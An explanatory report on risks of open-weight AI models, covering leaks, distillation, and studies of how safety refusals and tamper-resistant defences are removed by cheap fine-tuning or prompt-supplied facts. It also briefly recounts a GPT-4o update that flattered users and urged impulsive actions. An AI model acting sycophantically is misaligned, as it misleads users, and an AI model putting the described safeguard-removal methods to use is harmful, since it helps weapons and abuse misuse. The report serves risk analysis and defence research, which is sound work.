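# Accountability and safety checks against misuse of widely copied AI models

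## What does a developer lose when a model is copied?

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

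Some developers keep a model's weights on machines they control. People use these closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through a service the developer runs. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek do this, as does OpenAI for some of its models. These models are usually called open-weight rather than open-source because the training data and code often stay private. Open release lets researchers study the model directly and lets a hospital or bank run it without sending data elsewhere. It also means that nobody can switch the model off for the people who depend on it. But nobody can switch it off for people who misuse it either, which raises the questions of which safety checks still work once strangers have copies and who is accountable for the harm they cause.

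Anyone who downloads a model can also change it. The common method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, for instance to teach a general model the vocabulary of tax law. Others can then fine-tune the resulting model, called a derivative, or merge it with another model, so a popular release may have several generations of derivatives. Most of this is ordinary engineering. It becomes tampering when the aim is to add harmful abilities or remove safeguards, such as the refusals a developer has trained into the model. Some safeguards withstand more fine-tuning than others, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any of them.

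### How a model gets out

The simplest way for a model to be copied is deliberate release, where the developer uploads the weights and the public downloads them. The developer at least chooses when to release the model and can test it first.

A leak or theft takes away the developer's choice about whether to release the model's weights. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, acknowledges in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that even a cautious release to a small group of outside testers carries some risk that the weights will leak. A leak has the same technical effect as an open release, except that the developer may not know it has happened. The legal position differs because the people holding the files never accepted any terms.

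Distillation can copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. One developer sends many questions to another's model and trains a new model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories and argues in the same post for export controls on chips.

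Later accusations have been harder to assess. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that the evidence was missing (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

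Whatever the truth of these cases, a distilled model has new weights, so it is not a copy in the sense that matters for control. A copy in that sense is any set of the original weights, changed or unchanged, outside the developer's hands. The original's developer has lost some of its lead, and Anthropic argues that the original's safeguards are unlikely to carry over into the new model. But the developer still runs the original and can police its use, whereas a developer whose weights are out cannot police the use of the copies.

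### What the developer could do before

The developer of a closed model can identify its users, filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, patch the model and withdraw it. Anthropic's post shows how closely a developer can monitor its users. The company matched payment methods and the timing of requests across accounts, and says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

Even with a closed model, a developer's control is imperfect. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. People also use cleverly worded requests to get closed models to do things they would normally refuse. The developer has the means to notice such misuse and respond, but no guarantee of success.

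Once a model's weights are out, the developer can no longer identify or monitor the people using the copies, because their conversations don't pass through its machines. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its open-weight gpt-oss models through its own service; they run on users' own equipment or at hosting companies. The developer also can't enforce the use of filters, which are usually separate programs that screen the question before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. It can publish filters alongside the weights, and honest businesses may welcome them, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. Refusals are trained into the weights themselves, so every copy keeps them until someone alters it.

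The loss is easiest to see when a developer needs to patch or withdraw a model, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. One was an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI served through ChatGPT, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluation with finding the fault, whereas OpenAI mentions early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Within a week of launch, OpenAI had removed the faulty version for every user, and no user had to do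 anything.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing models, at over 3 million a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have GPT-4o's fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but every existing copy of the first version would have kept working.

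### Who controls what

However, some of the developer's powers pass to whoever runs the model next. Partnership on AI examined this at an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, a site for sharing code. The table below draws on that work, with inference providers in a separate row.

| Actor | What it controls | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the original | Training data, tests before release, whether to release, licence terms | Copies already out |
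| Modifier: makes a derivative | What the derivative will do, and its documentation | Later changes by others |
| Hosting platform: stores models for download | Listings, search results, uploaders' accounts | A model running on a downloader's machine |
| Inference provider: runs models and sells access | Customer accounts, filters, logs, the power to cut someone off | Customers who leave, or who run the model themselves |
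| Application builder: puts a model into a product | The product's filters, user accounts and complaint channels | Other uses of the same model |
| User | The request, and what happens with the answer | Copies that other people hold |

Partnership on AI counts inference providers among the hosting services, and one company may well both offer models for download and run them for customers. A platform that only offers downloads cannot see what happens to a file after someone has taken it. But a company that runs the model for its customers has almost all the powers of a closed model's developer, and can decide for itself whether to use them.

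SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a company that sells access to open-weight models with their refusals removed. The company presents the service as a way for defenders to rehearse attacks. Customers can set up their own moderation, and the company had no robust identity checks at launch. Its models include a version of GLM-5.3, by the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to the article, Anthropic has warned that GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, at hacking.

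How much control inference providers could exert, if they all wanted to, depends on how many people use them instead of running models at home. Partnership on AI acknowledges that this is unclear. People are more likely to need a provider for large models, which require expensive hardware, than for small ones, which can run on a laptop.

One person can also fill several of the roles in the table. Somebody who downloads a model, alters it and runs it on a home computer is the modifier, the operator and the user, and no other party in the chain sees anything after the download. A model may also pass through many parties in several countries before it does any harm. Casper and colleagues point out that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to slip in harmful behaviour and harder to establish who was responsible.

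### How common altered copies are

Altered copies are easy to find. In May 2026, the American public radio network NPR found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one particular technique, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). The count leaves out models altered in other ways, shared elsewhere or kept private, and nobody knows how many of the listed models are used. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that figure covers a wider set of labels, so the two figures do not show growth between May and July.

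The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes tests by the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety. Altered models answered their questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Financial Times also used a freely available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered Llama then answered questions that the original had refused. This is good evidence that removing refusals now takes little time or equipment, but weaker evidence of danger, since the Financial Times gave no measure of how correct or useful the answers were, or of how much they added to what a search engine would find. Google replied that the technique is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own before launch.

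The largest numbers in that report come from the tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. He told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his software and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The report includes no independent check of these claims, and a high count is good publicity for him. Alice also has an interest, because it sells protection against the problem it describes. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that a laptop costing about 400 dollars is now enough.

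Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model that never refuses. Schwartz himself mentions security research and catching criminals, and a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might use one to simulate attacks. Weidmann objects more broadly to a handful of companies deciding what a model may discuss, and fears that unrestricted models will otherwise belong only to the powerful.

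The evidence that text models have caused actual harm is still thin. NPR calls it anecdotal, and its examples include a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. The evidence on image models is much stronger. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research by a large international group. Casper and colleagues say the same and cite, among others, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. The two sources are not fully independent, since Casper helped write both. But investigators have documented this misuse, and it involves models that were in circulation before people worried much about altered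 chatbots.

### What "detected" and "stopped" can mean

Proposals for dealing with copied models often promise to detect them or to stop them, and both words cover several different things.

Detecting a copy means recognising that a set of weights is a particular model or a descendant of one, while detecting misuse means finding out that somebody is doing harm with a model. Either can happen without the other. A hosting platform may know that an upload derives from Llama but not know what people do with it after downloading it. The police may find abusive images on a suspect's computer but be unable to tell which model made them. An inference provider that keeps logs is unusually well placed to detect both, because it holds the weights and can see the requests. When someone runs a model on a home computer, outsiders may be unable to detect either the copy or the misuse.

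"Stopped" is the more ambiguous word. It may mean that a hosting platform has unlisted the model, which makes it harder for new users to find, but everyone who already has the files keeps them and can upload them elsewhere. It may mean that cloud companies and inference providers refuse to run the model, which could matter a good deal if it is too large to run at home but hardly at all if it fits on a laptop. Or it may mean that the authorities have caught the person who misused it. An arrest can end that person's crimes and may deter others, but it leaves every other copy of the model in use.

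## What can be checked before the weights are released?

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. The developer therefore has to find out what it can about the model's dangers before releasing the weights.

The usual safety test is to send the finished model dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. That works reasonably well for a closed model, because the public uses it only as the developer runs it. But people can modify an open-weight model, so even a perfect refusal score is a poor guide to the versions they will be running a week after release. Casper and colleagues therefore consider it necessary to test open-weight models both as released and after deliberate tampering.

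### Testing for the worst case

In a worst-case test, the developer acts as an attacker would, altering its own model to make it as dangerous as possible, and then measures what the altered version can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who has skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

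The team began by making a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one copy further in biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

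According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, a threshold in the company's own risk policy. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High, for comparison. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology, and compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

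The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

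In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. This makes the result less reassuring for later models, which may overcome those weaknesses without special training in hacking.

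OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered version of gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. OpenAI also compared the altered version with other open-weight models, but did not give those models the same extra training. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger.

The upper limit on how dangerous an attacker could make the model is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try retraining the model on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. An attacker with better data or later tools might get further. OpenAI was also judging its own product. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the company's method from outside,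 but it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

### How many developers do this

Very few developers report testing what their models can do after tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded language model families released in 2025, based on download figures from October of that year. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported any such tests. The researchers also read the documentation of image and video models, chosen because people commonly use them for deepfakes, and found no mention of these tests. Developers may have run tests without reporting them.

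A later and wider count gave a similar result. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed a set of evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family fulfilled all of practices 1 to 4, and most fulfilled none of those four. Casper co-wrote both studies, so they are not entirely independent.

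At least one developer has since reported a test of this kind. Thinking Machines, an American company, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026, followed by a smaller version. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published at the end of that month, describes how it trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks. The company found no new danger compared with existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. They included FAR.AI, which tested it on weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for signs of scheming or sabotage.

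As Thinking Machines describes it, this exercise was narrower than OpenAI's. The company removed the refusals but does not mention training the variants to be better at biology or hacking, which a well-funded attacker might do. The post also gives conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot check how close the comparison was.

### Turning test results into a decision

After testing a model, its developer still has to decide how much danger would be too much to release it. The most detailed attempt to answer that question for open-weight models is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which comes from China. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, so Z.ai helped write rules that others may use to judge its own releases.

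The framework asks the developer to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment** covers where and under what oversight people will run the model. With open weights the answer is almost anywhere, from a hospital to a private laptop, and the developer cannot impose conditions.
- **Threat source** covers who might cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the developer's own. An ordinary user does not need to know how to alter a model if a professional team has already done it and posted the result.
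- **Enabling capability** covers what the model makes possible. For an open-weight model, the developer should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, which is what worst-case tests try to find out.
- **Societal resilience** covers how well society can withstand the harm, for instance through better-defended software or checks by companies that make DNA to order.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. An open release makes the first two factors worse, so under the framework an open-weight model crosses the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

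| Zone | Meaning | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

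The scheme depends heavily on judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" over a separate test for each of the four factors, and they give developers no numbers for weighing one factor against another. Two careful companies could therefore put the same model in different zones. There is also no agreed way to measure society's resilience, so a company that wants to release a model could persuade itself that society is more resilient than it is.

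A model can also move from green to red after release without any change to the weights, because someone may find a better way to train it for harm or connect it to more powerful tools. The framework acknowledges this but offers little against it, since the developer can no longer suspend anything. It says that mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". The post-release measures it lists include tracing altered copies, identity checks and monitoring by hosting platforms, and shared arrangements for warnings and incidents. All of these rely on the cooperation of other organisations, and none works on a copy on a private computer. Society can still try to defend itself better, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, but that would be just as necessary without the framework.

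### Releasing in stages

For models in the yellow zone, the main alternative to immediate publication is staged release. The developer lets a few people use the model first, watches what happens, and publishes the weights only if the results are good enough. It can cut off access at any point before the weights are published.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk that people could use the model's abilities for attack as well as defence. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its own service. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account is based on a statement by Z.ai and does not include what the partners found or what finding would have stopped the release.

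Staging may have given defenders time to prepare, but it did not prevent the version without refusals that abliteration.ai now sells.

Thinking Machines proposes a longer series of stages. Selected defenders would get access first, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the model. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, and safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is the most interesting stage, because the developer can see what people try to train the model to do and can still stop them. It is also riskier than ordinary access, since users can train the model to do things it would otherwise refuse. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so the proposal suits its business.

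Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that Inkling's full weights were already on Hugging Face and that the model was now available on Tinker, so the public had no monitored period of use before the download. The company did hold back the weights of the smaller version until it had finished testing. It justifies releasing both models by saying that neither is among the most capable and that comparable or stronger models can already be downloaded.

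A monitored period is useful only if the developer is prepared to act on what it learns. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end in publishing the weights, but it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping, though it has promised a more detailed framework. A trial period with little visible misuse is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people who plan to misuse a model have good reason to wait if they expect the weights to follow soon. A more detailed framework may not solve this problem.

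### How much a release adds

OpenAI and Thinking Machines defended their releases by comparing them with what people could already download. They were estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A model that can explain how to make a poison adds little risk if ten others explain it equally well. Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that a broad consensus had formed around judging open models this way.

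The result of a pre-release check depends heavily on which existing models the new one is compared with. These include closed models, and NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that users can sometimes persuade closed models to answer requests they would normally refuse, or fine-tune them through the developer's service. But the agency also finds that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall, so two models with the same test scores may offer quite different opportunities for misuse.

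The marginal risk of releasing a model has to be weighed against what would be lost by withholding it, most clearly in research. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined how researchers use AI models. Most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings required the weights, while researchers with closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and read the answers. This research includes work on safety. Thinking Machines argues that people understand how shallow trained refusals are only because researchers could study open weights. Without open models, outsiders would be unable to check many of a developer's claims about its own safeguards.

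Open weights also reduce the power of a few large companies. A business can build a product on a model it runs itself, without paying a competitor for every request. Speakers of smaller languages can adapt a model to their language even if its developer had no commercial reason to do so. Supporters also see a political benefit, because people who can inspect and change a model don't have to accept the opinions and priorities its developer trained into it. Casper and colleagues take the risks of open release seriously, but they accept that keeping some models closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

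The most direct reply to worries about misuse is that open-weight models also help defenders. A security team can run one on its own machines while it investigates a break-in, without depending on an outside company's rules about what the model may discuss. Defenders can also adapt the models to their needs. Thinking Machines mentions the winners of a hacking-defence competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. It also cites gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of filters that OpenAI made from its own open-weight models.

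Together, these points make a strong case for release whenever a comparable model is already public. Withholding the new model denies it to researchers and defenders but barely inconveniences attackers, who can use the old one. It is much less clear whether defenders gain more than attackers from a model that is well ahead of the others. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, and repairing them all takes time even when a model finds the flaws.

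The main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that each release changes the baseline for the next. If developers may publish any model that scores at most five per cent above the best one already available, ten releases at that limit raise the best available score by 63 per cent without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps does not bring open-weight models to a dangerous level unnoticed.

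The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American closed models in August 2026. If that gap holds, the public will be able to download models with abilities that worry closed-model developers soon after those abilities first appear. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. That recommendation becomes harder to defend as the best closed models improve, because a model can then qualify for lighter checks while being more dangerous than any that existed when the framework was published. In the framework, Tse and colleagues do recognise that small risks add up, and they ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

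A fixed limit on absolute risk would in principle deal with the problem, but a single developer cannot enforce one. If it holds back a model and a competitor publishes a similar one, the danger arises anyway and the careful developer loses users. The limit therefore has to bind most of the developers capable of exceeding it. EU law requires some developers of open-weight models to evaluate them. In the United States, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026, but it has disclosed little about how the review works. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that many American companies use and those from American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI. If he is right, the review omits the models that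 developers cannot withdraw after release.

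## Can safeguards in the weights survive modification?

A developer can still try to make a published model hard to misuse. Even accurate filters don't help with this, because anyone who has the model on their own computer can run it without them.

A safeguard can accompany every copy of a model only if it is part of the weights. Users can change the weights, so the safeguard must also survive further training. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that the best-known safeguards do not survive it because they only suppress a model's knowledge. According to the post, suppression has a chance of working only where people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

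### Refusals and unlearning

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A language model first learns from a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or asks people to rate its answers and rewards it for the kind they prefer. The model learns to recognise and decline certain requests, but it keeps what it learned in pretraining, including whatever it learned about a toxin it now declines to discuss.

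This is why refusals are easy to remove. The attacker only has to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, without teaching it anything new. *TamperBench* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing models under tampering, cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may unintentionally damage the safeguards. Tse and colleagues count this among the accident risks of open release. The company may not notice the damage unless it repeats the safety tests afterwards.

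Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Researchers start with a trained model and two collections of text, one on the subject they want it to forget and one on everything they want it to keep. In a method called circuit breaking, they train it further so that the first collection scrambles its internal activity while its response to the second stays the same. The model then does badly on questions about the forbidden subject.

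Unlearning seems to leave most of the targeted knowledge in the model and mainly make it harder to reach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. A model that had lost the knowledge would need far more examples to relearn it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attack by attacking it repeatedly during training. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed the best-known method, called TAR, in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. In each round, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how readily the attacked version gives harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack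 would achieve less. The developer also has to stop the model from becoming useless in the process, so the training minimises a sum of two terms:

harm after the simulated attack + λ × damage to ordinary answers

The number λ is the weight the developer gives to ordinary usefulness. A higher λ keeps the model more helpful but gives it less protection.

A later method, SEAM (Wang and colleagues, 2025), trains a model so that fine-tuning it for harm should also make it worse at everything else, leaving it too damaged to be useful.

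Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that need little computing power and no further training. These raised the share of harmful requests that the protected models answered from below 10 per cent in nearly every test to between 16 and 96 per cent. The researchers counted a request as answered if any of many attempts succeeded, so a single attempt would usually do worse. TAR held up much better than SEAM. The attacks worked because the models still had the knowledge needed to answer. When the researchers added a defence against these attacks to the training, the success rates fell by only 10 to 20 per cent.

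Defences also look weaker when people other than their inventors test them. The inventors often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

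Qi and colleagues investigated this gap in a December 2024 paper on evaluating the durability of safeguards for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite it as finding that test results depend heavily on the exact settings of the attack, and that a defence that withstands one attack may fail against another. An inventor can therefore see a defence hold under a handful of settings and honestly report that it is durable, even though an attacker who keeps changing the settings may eventually break it.

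Making safeguards more durable can also make a model less useful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi and colleagues and a second team both found that TAR made models less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone. A developer competing for users has little reason to accept these losses for protection that lasts a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

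### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, the study behind EleutherAI's post, tested a different approach. Because removing knowledge from a finished model is so difficult, it may be better to keep the model from ever learning it. Researchers from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to biological weapons.

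The filtering had two stages. The researchers first drew up a list of terms common in such texts and searched every document for them. Over 90 per cent of documents had too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest. The process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had flagged. This removed about 8 per cent of the main training data, including many harmless documents.

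The team tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, where they could not compare the possible answers. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the wording. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension on standard tests, but warn that removing so much text might have effects that such tests miss.

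The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific texts about those subjects for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens (words and word fragments). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. The team did not test TAR, the best-known rival, which it considered expensive and delicate. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering is therefore attractive even to a developer that worries only about accidents, because an honest company can adapt the model without weakening the safeguard.

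O'Brien (2026) writes on his page at the online forum LessWrong that the filtered models could improve with fine-tuning but remained well below the unfiltered one. Casper overstated this result when he told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

The safeguard failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then answered well, because they lacked the facts but could still understand them when given. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. None of the defences they tried withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied facts.

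How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. The test gave the model exactly the right passage, but an attacker would first have to find it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and that a model ignorant of a subject may also search poorly. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues also suggested that a model with a search tool would add little danger, because a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake. He wrote in autumn 2026 that he can program well himself and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Having the right documents is only part of carrying out a complicated project, and a capable model can help with much of the rest. He worries that the original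 paper was too optimistic, and he considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models.

Another objection is that a capable enough model could work out the missing facts for itself. One LessWrong commenter argued that a model that knows ordinary chemistry could figure out how a bomb works without having read about bombs, and that preventing this would require removing the chemistry or weakening the model's reasoning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are too weak to settle the question. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half the questions on the standard biology test, and none of the models were competitive with others of their size. O'Brien himself expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

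Filtering training data also seems to work better against some dangers than others. A model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, which come from a small part of its training data, but it doesn't need any particular document to write abuse or go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that filtering can remove knowledge but is much less effective against bad behaviour that requires none.

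The team also tried teaching the models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. The researchers speculate that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

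### Filtering in widely used models

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, but with less success. Wallace and colleagues carried out OpenAI's worst-case tests, and Casper and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the filtering was ineffective. OpenAI has not published precise details of what it removed or how, so it is hard to say why. The filter may have missed too much, or a larger model may have learned enough from the documents that remained. A post on O'Brien's page says that Anthropic obtained results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance* with different methods, which suggests that the original finding was not a fluke but doesn't explain why OpenAI's filtering failed.

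The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, filtered out cyber-related material while training Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company announced the model in October 2026 and planned to release it with open weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody had independently verified these results.

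The reduction is real but small, and K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3. NIST, the American standards agency, published tests by its AI evaluation centre and the UK's AI Security Institute in which K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. K3 was well behind the best American models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while they reached step 28.5. Moonshot's filtering may therefore have slowed the growth of hacking ability in open-weight models, but did not reverse it.

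Hacking is difficult to filter because fixing security flaws takes much the same knowledge as exploiting them, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at general coding. The effect may also have been modest because the filtering started late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions filtering only in two later stages of training. If Moonshot didn't filter the pretraining data, the model would have learned a good deal about hacking before those stages. The company's scores are for the unmodified model, so they don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing points.

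### What tampering costs

An attacker can run several hundred steps of fine-tuning quickly and for little money. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours for 10,000 steps on two Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, so 500 steps would take about 50 minutes. If each processor costs three dollars an hour to rent, the 500 steps would cost about 5 dollars and the full 10,000 about 100. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Time and cost depend on the model's size and the amount of text in each step, so step counts from different studies are only roughly comparable.

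Going from a few hundred steps to 10,000 is also easy. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, somebody who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run many more. The same attacker could therefore defeat a defence that withstands ten times as many steps with a slightly larger budget.

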